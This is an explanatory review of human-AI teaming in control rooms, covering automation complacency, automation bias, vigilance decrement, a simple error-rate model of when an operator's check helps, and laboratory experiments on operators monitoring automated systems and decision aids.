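# Human-AI teaming in control rooms: assisting operators or replacing them, and the evidence on automation complacency

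## What control room operators do, and four ways to share the work with AI

A control room is where a small staff runs a system that is too large, dangerous or spread out to run from beside the machinery. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, power grids, railways and air traffic are all run this way. An operator is anyone who watches and controls the system from that room, including grid dispatchers, rail signallers and air traffic controllers.

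Automatic controls have done part of this work for decades. Newer software, much of it built with machine learning, can also diagnose faults, recommend actions and, in some plants, carry them out. A person and such software working on one task is usually called human-AI teaming. Whoever installs the software has to choose how much of the decision-making it takes over. It can do the operator's job, or it can assist an operator who keeps final authority, meaning the right to accept, change or reject what the software proposes or does. The case for keeping the operator is largely that a person would catch machine errors, but people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Psychologists were studying this problem long before current AI systems existed, so much of the evidence comes from older automation such as alarms, autopilots and rule-based schedulers.

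### A shift, and supervisory control

A shift in a highly automated power station or chemical plant begins with an important handover. Bainbridge (1983) notes in *Ironies of Automation* that operators who ran a process by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it before taking charge. After the handover, the automatic controls can hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets for hours while the operator looks over the displays, answers the telephone, deals with maintenance crews and fills in a log.

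Alarms interrupt this work. Most have minor causes, such as a sensor that has drifted or a pump that has stopped and been replaced by its standby. The operator acknowledges the alarm, looks for the cause and follows a written procedure. Start-ups and shutdowns are busier, because many variables change at once and people often do more of the work by hand. An operator may go a whole career without a serious emergency. If one happens, many alarms can sound together, and the operator has to work out quickly which procedure fits, or whether any does. Procedures cannot cover every possibility, so employers count on operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

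Some control rooms are busier. An air traffic controller with a full sector, or a signaller at a busy junction, has to make decisions constantly to manage the traffic. Their work becomes more like a power station operator's as software takes over the routine part.

Engineers use the term supervisory control for the operator's job in an automated plant, which is to oversee machines that do the direct controlling. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) gives an early account of it in a review of how people might run underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In direct teleoperation, the operator's hand commands every movement of the arm. Under supervisory control, a computer at the far end reads its own sensors and drives its own motors, while the operator gives it goals, watches the results, changes its instructions and steps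 in when needed. A plant operator does the same when setting the desired level in a tank and leaving an automatic controller to open and close the valve.

People often describe any sharing of work between operators and AI as "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase, consider its usual definition so vague that it is practically meaningless. They distinguish a loop of information from a loop of control. Someone whom a colleague keeps "in the loop" receives news and normally need not act on it, whereas in a control loop signals come in from sensors and commands go back out to the machinery. An operator may have every reading on a screen and still have no practical way to change the outcome. Because the phrase covers both that operator and one who must approve each action, it is of little use for comparing control rooms. It is more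 useful to ask what the software does by itself and what happens if the operator does nothing.

### The four arrangements

Take a transmission line in a power grid that is about to carry more current than it safely can.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI only monitors and warns. It forecasts an overload and raises an alert, and the operator works out the cause, chooses a remedy and carries it out. Advisory AI also recommends a remedy, such as reducing output at one power station and raising it at another, but the remedy takes effect only if the operator carries it out or approves it. In a veto arrangement, the software announces the same change and makes it unless the operator stops it. Under full automation, the software decides and acts, and operators are not expected to check each action.

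What happens when an operator is asleep or on the telephone depends on the arrangement. Under a warning system or advisory AI, nobody stops the line from overloading. Under a veto arrangement or full automation, the software's choice takes effect, right or wrong. Advisory AI can also become full automation in practice without anyone redesigning it. If an operator approves every recommendation without reading it, the plant runs as it would under full automation, but more slowly, even though the operator still has final authority on paper.

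In closed-loop control, software reads the plant's sensors and moves its controls directly, with no human step in between. Usually a person nearby can switch the software off. If that person must check each move and stop the bad ones, the plant has a veto arrangement. It has full automation with a human fallback if the person only has to switch the software off when the plant as a whole malfunctions.

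Researchers use two scales to describe how people and machines share work. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Machines can take over any stage to any extent. The other scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank and ranks how independently the machine works, mainly in choosing and acting. Later authors usually give it ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ only in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

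| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | Stages in which the software works | Level for choosing and acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI watches and warns | No action | Gathering, analysing | 1 |
| Advisory AI | No action | Gathering, analysing, choosing; carrying out only after approval | 2 to 5 |
| Veto arrangement | The software's action goes ahead | All four | 6 |
| Full automation | The software's action goes ahead | All four | 7 to 10 |

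The two scales together give the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does, ranked by the stage it reaches and its independence at that stage. The ranking doesn't always determine which of two systems is more automated. For example, software that hides nine alarms in ten on its own authority is very independent at an early stage, while software that shows every alarm and then lists four possible remedies reaches a later stage with little independence. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems at all. The scales are good for sorting equipment, but experiments are needed to test whether they also predict what operators will do.

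### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes an irony that starts with designers, who regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix that includes the hardest work in the plant, and designers give little thought to supporting them. The operator's two main duties are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

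Bainbridge begins with the manual skill an operator needs to take over from an automatic system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when the automatic system fails. If the process then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was wrong. Something is probably already wrong when manual control is needed, so the operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average.

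Operators' knowledge of the process also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Even a well-trained operator needs a current picture of the process and where it is heading. That picture takes time to build, which is why some operators arrive early for the handover. An operator who has to step in suddenly after hours of watching automatic control has little information to act on.

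Bainbridge thinks monitoring is the worse task, although it looks easier. Studies of watchkeeping had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore monitor the process, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms are out of order. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. More fundamentally, Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions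 look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place, it is hard to see how far to trust it here.

The same argument applies when a computer gives advice. Bainbridge expects operators who follow advice to react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and to get no practice in thinking. If the computer's instructions leave the operator nothing to decide, the designer might as well have the computer operate the valve directly.

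In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge called for reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, to failures that unfold within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Elsewhere she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that is unrealistic. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

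Bainbridge based her argument in *Ironies of automation* (1983) on other people's studies and a few observations, and ran no experiment for it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual, and she describes the monitoring job as "very boring but very responsible". Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields that depend on technology to find where the ironies persist.

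### Five things that go wrong

Later researchers separate several problems that Bainbridge treated together. Suppose a level sensor sticks, causing the automatic controller to slowly overfill a tank, while a second, independent gauge shows the true level. The operator can fail in at least five ways.

An operator who has watched a gauge for two hours may miss its slow rise. This is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection of rare signals as time spent watching grows, and it also affects people working without automation, such as a ship's lookout. An operator five minutes into her shift may fail to check another gauge because its controller has been right all year. This is automation complacency, which means checking a reliable automatic system less than its real failure rate warrants and so missing its failures. Because the definition depends on the failure rate, missing one failure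 does not prove complacency. A person who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be using her attention sensibly.

Now suppose diagnostic software wrongly recommends more inflow, and she opens the valve without reading the gauge. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning, instead of looking at the evidence. Unlike complacency, which concerns how often she checks, automation bias concerns what she decides.

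She may instead notice the overfilling at once but need ten minutes to work out which valves are open and where the water is going. She is out of the loop, meaning she no longer follows the process closely enough to take over quickly. She lacks situation awareness, which is knowing what the process is doing, what it means and what comes next. Or she may understand the situation perfectly and take manual control, but swing the level from too high to too low because she last did this by hand four years ago. This is skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice.

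These problems have different causes and different remedies. A rest break may restore vigilance but does nothing for skill decay, which develops over months or years and can be reversed with practice. An operator can fall out of the loop within a single shift and recover once she has had time to check the state of the system.

The literature separates complacency from automation bias less clearly than the example does. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct automation, and tied wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. On the definition above, someone who does nothing because no alarm sounded may also be showing automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, noted that researchers had typically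 treated the two separately, and it offers a single model of both based on attention. It reports that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Control room operators face that load when they also have to answer the telephone and deal with maintenance crews.

### When a human check helps

Whether the operator's check is worth having, given all this, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an AI makes a long series of decisions and an operator checks each of them. Three probabilities describe the pair:

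- e, the probability that the AI's decision is wrong;
- c, the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the operator notices and corrects;
- q, the wrong-override rate, the share of the AI's correct actions that the operator replaces with a wrong one.

The final action can be wrong in two ways. The AI errs and the operator lets the error through, which happens with probability e(1 − c). Or the AI is right and the operator spoils its decision, which happens with probability (1 − e)q. Both cannot happen to the same decision, so the probabilities add:

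pair's error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)q

Under full automation the error is simply e. Subtracting the pair's error from e leaves ec − (1 − e)q, and this is positive only if

e × c > (1 − e) × q

The left side is the rate at which the operator removes errors, and the right side is the rate at which the operator adds them. Because a good AI is nearly always right, the operator has far more opportunities to add an error than to remove one.

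Suppose an AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong (e = 0.01), and an operator catches 80% of those errors (c = 0.8) but wrongly overrides 0.5% of the AI's correct decisions (q = 0.005). In 10,000 decisions, the AI makes 100 errors, and the operator misses 20 of them. The operator also overrides about 50 of the 9,900 correct decisions. Together they make about 70 errors (0.7%), compared with 100 (1%) for the AI alone, so the operator's check is worth having. If the operator caught fewer than about 50% of the AI's errors, the check would add more errors than it removed.

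If the AI improves tenfold, it makes one error in a thousand decisions (e = 0.001). In this example, the operator catches 30% of those errors (c = 0.3) and wrongly overrides 0.1% of correct actions (q = 0.001). In 10,000 decisions, the operator misses 7 of the AI's 10 errors and wrongly overrides about 10 correct decisions. Together they err 0.17% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the AI alone. The operator makes the outcome worse despite wrongly overriding correct actions at one-fifth the rate of the operator working with the weaker AI. At this override rate, the operator would have to catch 99.9% of the AI's errors to break even.

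Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. Wilson and colleagues report a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on decision tasks but raised it on tasks that involved creating something. It also lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, and raised it otherwise. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that people who are less accurate than the machine will often be wrong when they disagree with it. The survey covered decision systems in general, though, so its averages don't show whether trained operators in a particular control room would do better with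 AI.

Counting errors also treats all of them as equally bad. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an analysis of whether a person or a machine should detect failures, uses expected value instead. It requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the person and for the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The same weighting works for the pair. Let a missed AI error cost M and a wrong override cost W. The check then pays if

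e × c × M > (1 − e) × q × W

For an AI that errs once in a thousand decisions, the operator's check reduces expected harm if a missed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong override. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, and a wrong override counts as one unit, full automation does 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of harm over 10,000 decisions. With the operator, the errors that get through do 7 × 100 = 700 units and the wrong overrides add about 10, for a total of about 710. The operator therefore cuts the expected harm by 29%, despite making more errors than the AI alone. At that ratio, even a catch rate of 1% would leave the expected harm roughly unchanged.

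Much therefore depends on whether wrong overrides do little harm. An unnecessary shutdown usually costs money and little else. But at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back emergency cooling water that the automatic system had correctly started, and part of the reactor core melted. It is therefore not safe to assume a ratio of 100 to 1 for a plant where the operator can switch off a protective system.

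The formula also omits the operator's work besides checking, such as running the plant when the software is unavailable. It treats c and q as fixed, although both will change with the arrangement. For instance, a short time limit for a veto gives the operator less time both to find an error and to make one.

The operator's catch rate, c, may itself fall as the AI's error rate, e, falls. An operator who has seen no errors for a year has much less reason to look for them than one who sees an error every day. This is complacency, and the laboratory experiments on it examine how much a machine's record of reliability changes the way people watch it. The lumberjack model makes the related claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. In the two examples, e fell by a factor of ten, but the number of errors the operator caught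 in 10,000 decisions fell from 80 to 3, a factor of almost 27, because the catch rate dropped too. With only 3 errors caught, the check still reduces the total number of errors only if the operator wrongly overrides fewer than about 3 of every 10,000 correct decisions. A plant that measures its operators' catch rate when the AI errs once in a hundred decisions cannot assume the same rate after an upgrade cuts the errors to one in a thousand.

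## Watching reliable automation: the laboratory experiments

### The clock test

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge put on effective watching comes from research that began with a wartime problem. Radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looked for the small blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to do well. According to *Workload Transition*, a book from the National Academies Press, they still missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

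In 1948 Mackworth published results from the Clock Test, a simulated radar display. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours in equal steps, one each second. At long and irregular intervals it took a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw it. On average they missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second, and after that the miss rate hardly changed.

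Psychologists have two main explanations for this vigilance decrement. The first is that the watch gives people so little to do that their alertness drops and their minds wander. The second is that the watch is too hard, because comparing every step with the last one, second after second, uses up attention faster than it can recover. Making the watch more demanding should therefore help if the first explanation is right and hurt if the second is.

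Much of the evidence favours depletion. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on attention and automation, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) cite several studies in which monitoring proved stressful and mentally demanding, even when the person doing it looked idle. They also describe an experiment whose result depletion does not easily explain. Casner and Schooler had pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. With higher automation and nothing to do, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters, although they could have been planning the rest of the flight. Pilots with nothing to do have little reason to be depleted, so each explanation may apply to a different kind of monitoring.

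Peter Hancock, a human-factors psychologist, argued in 2013 that experimenters largely create the decrement by giving people a dull task and no reason of their own to keep at it. The radar observers are evidence against the strong form of this view, because they had a reason to keep watching and the problem appeared in aircraft before anyone studied it in a laboratory. But long flights are also tiring, and tiredness can't be separated from the effect of watching in the wartime reports. Gouraud and colleagues report that Mosier and others examined incidents that aircrew had reported to NASA and found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of those with suspected over-reliance on automation. Pilots don't file reports about flights on which they noticed everything, so the figure doesn't measure how often vigilance fails.

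Mackworth's half-hour should not be applied directly to a control room. Someone watching a pointer that moves every second can miss a signal in the briefest lapse, whereas the level in a large tank may drift for minutes before it matters. Operators also have a telephone and a log to break up the shift.

### Three jobs on one screen

The first experiments to show complacency in people's performance came 45 years later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 non-pilots worked through a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

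Each participant had three tasks in separate windows of the screen: keeping a drifting circle centred with a joystick, holding two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and watching four gauges. Only the gauge task was automated. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. When the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the software reset the gauge within four seconds. When the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the fault cleared.

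For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Over the 100 minutes that the automation ran, it missed 20 malfunctions for each person with constant high reliability, 70 for each person with constant low reliability, and 45 for each person in the varying group. The two constant groups also averaged 45, so the design holds the average workload steady between constant and varying reliability.

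The researchers trained participants for ten minutes on doing all three jobs by hand and asked them to give each equal attention. They then told participants that the gauges were now automated and to concentrate on tracking and fuel. They also warned that the automation was not fully reliable and that participants were responsible for catching its misses.

Participants in the varying group caught more than 80% of the automation's misses after the fourth block. The group with constant reliability caught about a third on average. People monitoring by hand in this simulation detected over 70% of malfunctions. The gap between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in each of the eleven blocks that followed. Reaction times did not differ, so the varying group's accuracy did not come from slower responses, and its tracking was no worse. For the last 20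 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automation to imitate a complete breakdown. The constant group then improved, since it had to find every malfunction itself, but it never reached the varying group's level.

The formula for the pair's error gives an odd result here. Automation that misses 2 malfunctions in 16, watched by someone who catches a third of those misses, lets about 8% of all malfunctions through. Automation that misses 4.5 in 16 on average, watched by someone who catches four in five, lets through about 6%. In this simulation the worse machine belonged to the better pair. (The sum leaves out wrong overrides, which hardly arise when the only possible action is to reset a gauge.)

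The researchers had predicted the gap from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If the automation's performance keeps changing, the view never settles. As predicted, it mattered whether reliability stayed constant, but the results do not show that more reliable automation makes people more complacent. Participants with 56% reliability did no better than those with 87.5%, although with presumably six people in each of those subgroups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites a later experiment in which people caught more failures as reliability fell, although even with poor automation they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

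### One job, and one failure

When watching the gauges was the participants' only task, they caught the automation's misses very efficiently, and varying its reliability made no difference. Similarly, in an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people who only had to look for conflicts between aircraft were no worse at spotting those that a computer aid missed than people who had no aid.

The likely reason is competition for attention. Tracking and fuel management change from second to second, and neglecting them lowers the score at once. The automation usually handles the gauges, so a person doing all three tasks looks where attention is most obviously needed. When people monitor only the gauges, the automation's reliability no longer affects where they look. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to remove the problem by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen.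 Neither worked, perhaps because people can look at a gauge while thinking about another task.

These results seem to clash with the clock test, in which people had only one job and did badly, but the two tasks are very different. Mackworth's watchers spent two hours looking for a pointer to take a slightly longer step, and waited up to several minutes for each one. The gauge watchers worked in half-hour sessions, and in most sessions they had something to catch several times, often more. The difference matters for a plant because the remedies conflict. Giving an operator a second job may relieve a long empty watch, but it also creates the competition for attention that makes people neglect a reliable machine.

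An obvious weakness of the gauge experiment is that no control room would accept software that missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they had not tested this. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, published by Molloy and Parasuraman in 1996, came closer. In its half-hour sessions, the automation failed only once, early for some participants and late for others. Participants who were also busy with other tasks were less likely to catch the failure than those who only watched the gauges, and the busy participants were less likely to catch it late in the session than early. Their monitoring thus got worse within half an hour, even though the automation had worked perfectly until the failure. Because each person yields a single hit or miss, the design can compare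 groups but cannot measure an individual's complacency.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Parasuraman published with Dietrich Manzey, traces both complacency and automation bias to attention. In their model, users are likely to give an automated task too little attention when the system performs well, they trust it and their workload is heavy. They then miss problems that the machine fails to report. When it gives wrong advice, they either don't compare it with the raw readings or look at the readings without taking them in. Because the machine is usually right, this neglect usually has no bad consequences, and each uneventful hour gives users a little more reason to look elsewhere. An error with visible consequences can reverse this, but such errors are rare in a well-run plant.

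On this account, lecturing people about staying alert should do little, and their survey of the experiments supports this. Experts as well as novices show complacency, and simple practice does not remove it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. The finding about teams is a problem for control rooms, many of which rely on a second person to check the first. The survey's claim about experts rests mostly on simulations, and whether such results carry over to professional operators at their own consoles is disputed.

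The word "prevent" is also strong. Most of these experiments compare group averages, and a measure that does not eliminate an effect can still reduce it a good deal. An employer deciding whether to pay for training would want to know how much it reduces the effect.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Complacency means checking too seldom, so a missed failure does not prove it. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, therefore argued that most of the research had not shown complacency at all. Even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, because they begin and end between checks, so researchers have to show that the person checked less often than the best policy required. Merritt and colleagues also note that studies are circular when they infer complacency from a missed failure and then use it to explain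 the miss.

In the 1992 experiment, a malfunction lasted ten seconds if nobody corrected it. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and always recognised a malfunction when one was present would catch one in three, about the same share as the constant-reliability group caught.

Whether one look in 30 seconds is too few depends on what a look costs. Let failures begin at a rate of λ per second and last T seconds, so that a look finds one in progress with a probability of about λ × T. Let a catch be worth V, and let each look cost k, for example in lost tracking accuracy. Looking then pays if

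λ × T × V > k

The more reliable automation had 2 misses in 600 seconds, each lasting 10 seconds, so λ × T is 1/30 and looking is worthwhile only if a catch is worth more than 30 looks. The less reliable automation had 7 misses, so λ × T is about 1/9 and a catch has to be worth only about nine looks. In this simple model, if looking is worthwhile, it is best to look once every ten seconds, since looking more often only finds the same failures twice. Otherwise it is best never to look. The experimenters did not tell participants what V or k was, and they had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks. Someone who followed that instruction would miss a lot of malfunctions.

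Two results in the same experiment suggest that the participants were not simply dividing their attention well. The two groups whose automation had constant reliability detected failures equally poorly, even though a look at the gauges was three and a half times as likely to find a failure under the less reliable automation. If participants had matched their attention to the odds, the two groups should have performed differently. Participants whose automation varied in reliability also caught more than twice as many failures as those with constant reliability, with no measurable loss on tracking, which suggests that the latter could have checked the gauges more often without tracking noticeably worse. Both results are inconclusive because the groups were small and the tracking scores may have been too coarse to register the effect of a glance at the gauges.

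To meet the objection, a test has to measure where and how often people look, and compare that with a standard worked out in advance. Eye trackers can do the measuring. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which people who missed automation failures had looked at the relevant part of the screen less than people who caught them. Gouraud and colleagues list several others in which people looked at the raw information less often with automation than when they did the job by hand. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because a person whose machine is usually right should look less than a person without one. The right standard is the best rate of looking for that machine, which depends on how often it fails and how much is lost by looking too often or too rarely. That rate is hard to calculate outside a simple task. Setting a standard is easier in experiments with decision aids, because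 the experimenter can decide in advance which readings are enough to check a piece of advice and then record which ones the participant opens.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten questionnaire items about using automation to ease one's workload and about the need to monitor it. They gave these to 475 people online, along with hypothetical situations in which respondents said how often they would check an automatic system. Attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Attitudes to workload did not predict them. No one in the study monitored anything, so it does not show what respondents would do in front of a screen.

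### Wandering minds

In the gauge experiment, participants shifted their attention from the automation to their other two jobs. An operator on a quiet night has no such jobs and may think about dinner or a family quarrel instead. In their review, Gouraud and colleagues suggested that complacency might lead to this kind of mind wandering, because trusting the machine frees up attention for private thoughts. They acknowledged that mind wandering could also lead to complacency.

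A year later, the same three researchers tested the idea in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). They recruited 16 volunteers who were new to the task from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where two of the researchers worked. Each volunteer spent two sessions of about 50 minutes, on different days, supervising an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. The drone met 67 clusters of obstacles in each session, and the autopilot turned the wrong way 5 times in one session and 27 times in the other. Volunteers had to acknowledge every manoeuvre with a click and order an emergency descent if a collision was coming. Roughly every two minutes, a second screen displayed questions about where their attention had been, how far they trusted the system, and how much mental effort the task needed.

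The autopilot's errors lowered people's trust in it, which averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale with the good autopilot and 2.9 with the bad one. But people's minds wandered equally often with both. The share of answers that reported thoughts unrelated to the task rose over time, from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. People who were thinking of something else also rated the task as less demanding, blinked more, and had slightly smaller pupils (3.75 millimetres, against 3.93 when they were concentrating). The smaller pupils and more frequent blinks suggest that they were taking in less of what was on the screen.

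This result does not support the idea that reliable machines make minds wander, but it is not decisive. Sixteen people may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and 50 minutes is short compared with the thousands of hours in which an operator learns to trust a system, as Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge. The volunteers also had to click at least twice for each cluster, which kept them busier than operators are on many night shifts.

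The experiment also does not show that people missed failures because their minds wandered. Volunteers caught an average of about 23 of the 27 errors in one session (87%) and 4.6 of the 5 in the other (92%). The paper attaches these figures to the opposite conditions, which is inconsistent with its own error counts. The researchers could compare thoughts with actions in the short stretches before the questions, but nobody missed a collision in those stretches. The only lapses there were missed acknowledgement clicks, and people who reported unrelated thoughts did not miss significantly more of them than people who said they had been concentrating.

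On-screen questions about an operator's attention interrupt the work, and operators have reasons not to admit to daydreaming. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, looked for signs in the eyes instead. They tried to separate disengagement, in which a person withdraws effort because nothing is required for the moment, from the slow loss of alertness over a long session, though the two usually occur together.

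Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. An autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers judged whether each change followed a simple rule. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Longer waits were rarer, so the next change did not become more predictable as a wait went on. Ficarella and colleagues assumed that long waits cause disengagement and that time spent on the task lowers vigilance.

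Longer waits made people slower to respond but no less accurate, and overall they judged 90% of the changes correctly. In the seconds before a change that followed a long wait, they made fewer saccades, the quick eye movements from one point to another, and held each fixation a little longer. As the task went on, by contrast, fixations became shorter, and blinks became longer and more frequent. Eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

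Although their eyes showed signs of falling vigilance, the volunteers were as accurate at the end as at the start and, if anything, slightly faster. The analysis may have hidden part of the problem, because Ficarella and colleagues left out every change that a volunteer did not respond to, which they put at about a tenth of the total. Those cases would matter most in a control room. It is also an assumption that a long wait produces disengagement. As the researchers point out, a person may respond slowly after a minute's pause simply because their finger is not ready on the key.

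They then trained a classifier to predict from the eye data whether a person's next response would be fast or slow. At its best, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that eye data contain some information about the next few seconds. An alarm for inattentive operators would need to be far more accurate, since operators would soon learn to ignore one that was wrong 44% of the time.

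## Decision aids in simulated process control rooms

### A life-support plant with hidden readings

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, to measure how thoroughly people check a machine's advice. AutoCAMS grew out of a task that Hockey and others designed to study how stress affects complex work.

Software in AutoCAMS keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range until a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor failing. A red alarm then comes on. The volunteer must work out the cause, order the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected part of the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the volunteer orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues. The volunteer also has two side tasks, entering the carbon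 dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of past values stay hidden until the volunteer clicks on them, and disappear after ten seconds. Researchers can see from a log of the clicks which readings each person opened and how long they spent on them. For most faults, two to four readings are enough to check a diagnosis. For the hardest ones, the volunteer must also make two adjustments and watch how the system responds, because the readings alone fit two possible causes.

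In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students run this simulated plant, 14 of them entirely by hand. The others had one of three aids, all of which named the fault when the alarm came on. The diagnosing aid did only that, the recommending aid also listed the actions to take, and the executing aid also carried them out once the student approved. The study did not test an aid that acts unless the operator vetoes it.

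The students came for two sessions of four and a half hours. In the first, they learned to find and manage every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test on it. On the second day, those with an aid practised using it. It made no mistakes during practice, but the researchers told them it was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Five 40-minute blocks followed, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and three groups had their aids in the other three. The aids correctly diagnosed all six faults in each of those three blocks, but misdiagnosed a seventh near the end of the fourth block.

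On the ordinary faults the aids did what designers hope for. Students using them ordered the right repair at the first attempt almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for the group working by hand. The executing aid gave the best results:

| Aid | Average time to the correct repair order | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
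| Diagnosing | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Recommending | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Executing | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Some of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the executing aid helped to control the oxygen. But all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, so students with the executing aid must have accepted it sooner. According to the logs, on the hardest faults these students opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the two adjustments that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right, which may be one reason they accepted it sooner. Checking was their only reason to adjust anything by hand, and Manzey and colleagues think that the students' habit of leaving such actions to the aid carried over into their checking.

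After the researchers took the aids away for the last block, all the groups could still diagnose faults. Students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid were also better than at the start at keeping oxygen in range, probably because they had practised. Students who had used the executing aid were slightly worse. This fits the lumberjack model, but the evidence is weak. The researchers pooled the two less automated groups to test the difference, and they had lost the oxygen data of four students in those groups. Nobody had used an aid for more than two hours, so the study does not measure loss of skill over months or years.

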